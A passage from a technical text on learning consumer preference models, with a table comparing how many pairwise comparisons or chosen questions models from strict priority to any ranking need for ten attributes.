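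The table compares the models for ten attributes with unknown directions. The numbers of random comparisons are upper bounds for 5% prediction error at 95% confidence, and the numbers of chosen questions are minimums for identifying the model exactly. The attributes are yes/no except in the threshold model, where they have ratings from 0 to 9. Every model in the table includes strict priority as a special case, but a model that needs more judgements does not always include one that needs fewer. For example, no tree in which one attribute decides at a time can represent weights of 7, 6, 5 and 3, and no weights can represent the buyer who wants a yellow laptop or a black desktop.

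| Model | What it can express beyond a plain order | Random comparisons | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Nothing | 501 | 32 |
| Groups of two | Any ranking of each pair's combinations | 610 | 40 |
| One condition per direction | Quiet if safe, lively if not | 800 | 54 |
| Split at the top attribute | A separate order for each of its values | 880 | 60 |
| Thresholds | Ignoring small differences, circular choices | 900 | 61 |
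| Trade-off weights | Several small advantages outweighing a large one | 1,700 | at least 73 |
| Full conditional tree | Order and directions that depend on all higher attributes | 24,600 | 1,770 |
| Any ranking | Everything except circular choices | 122,000 | about 8,800 |
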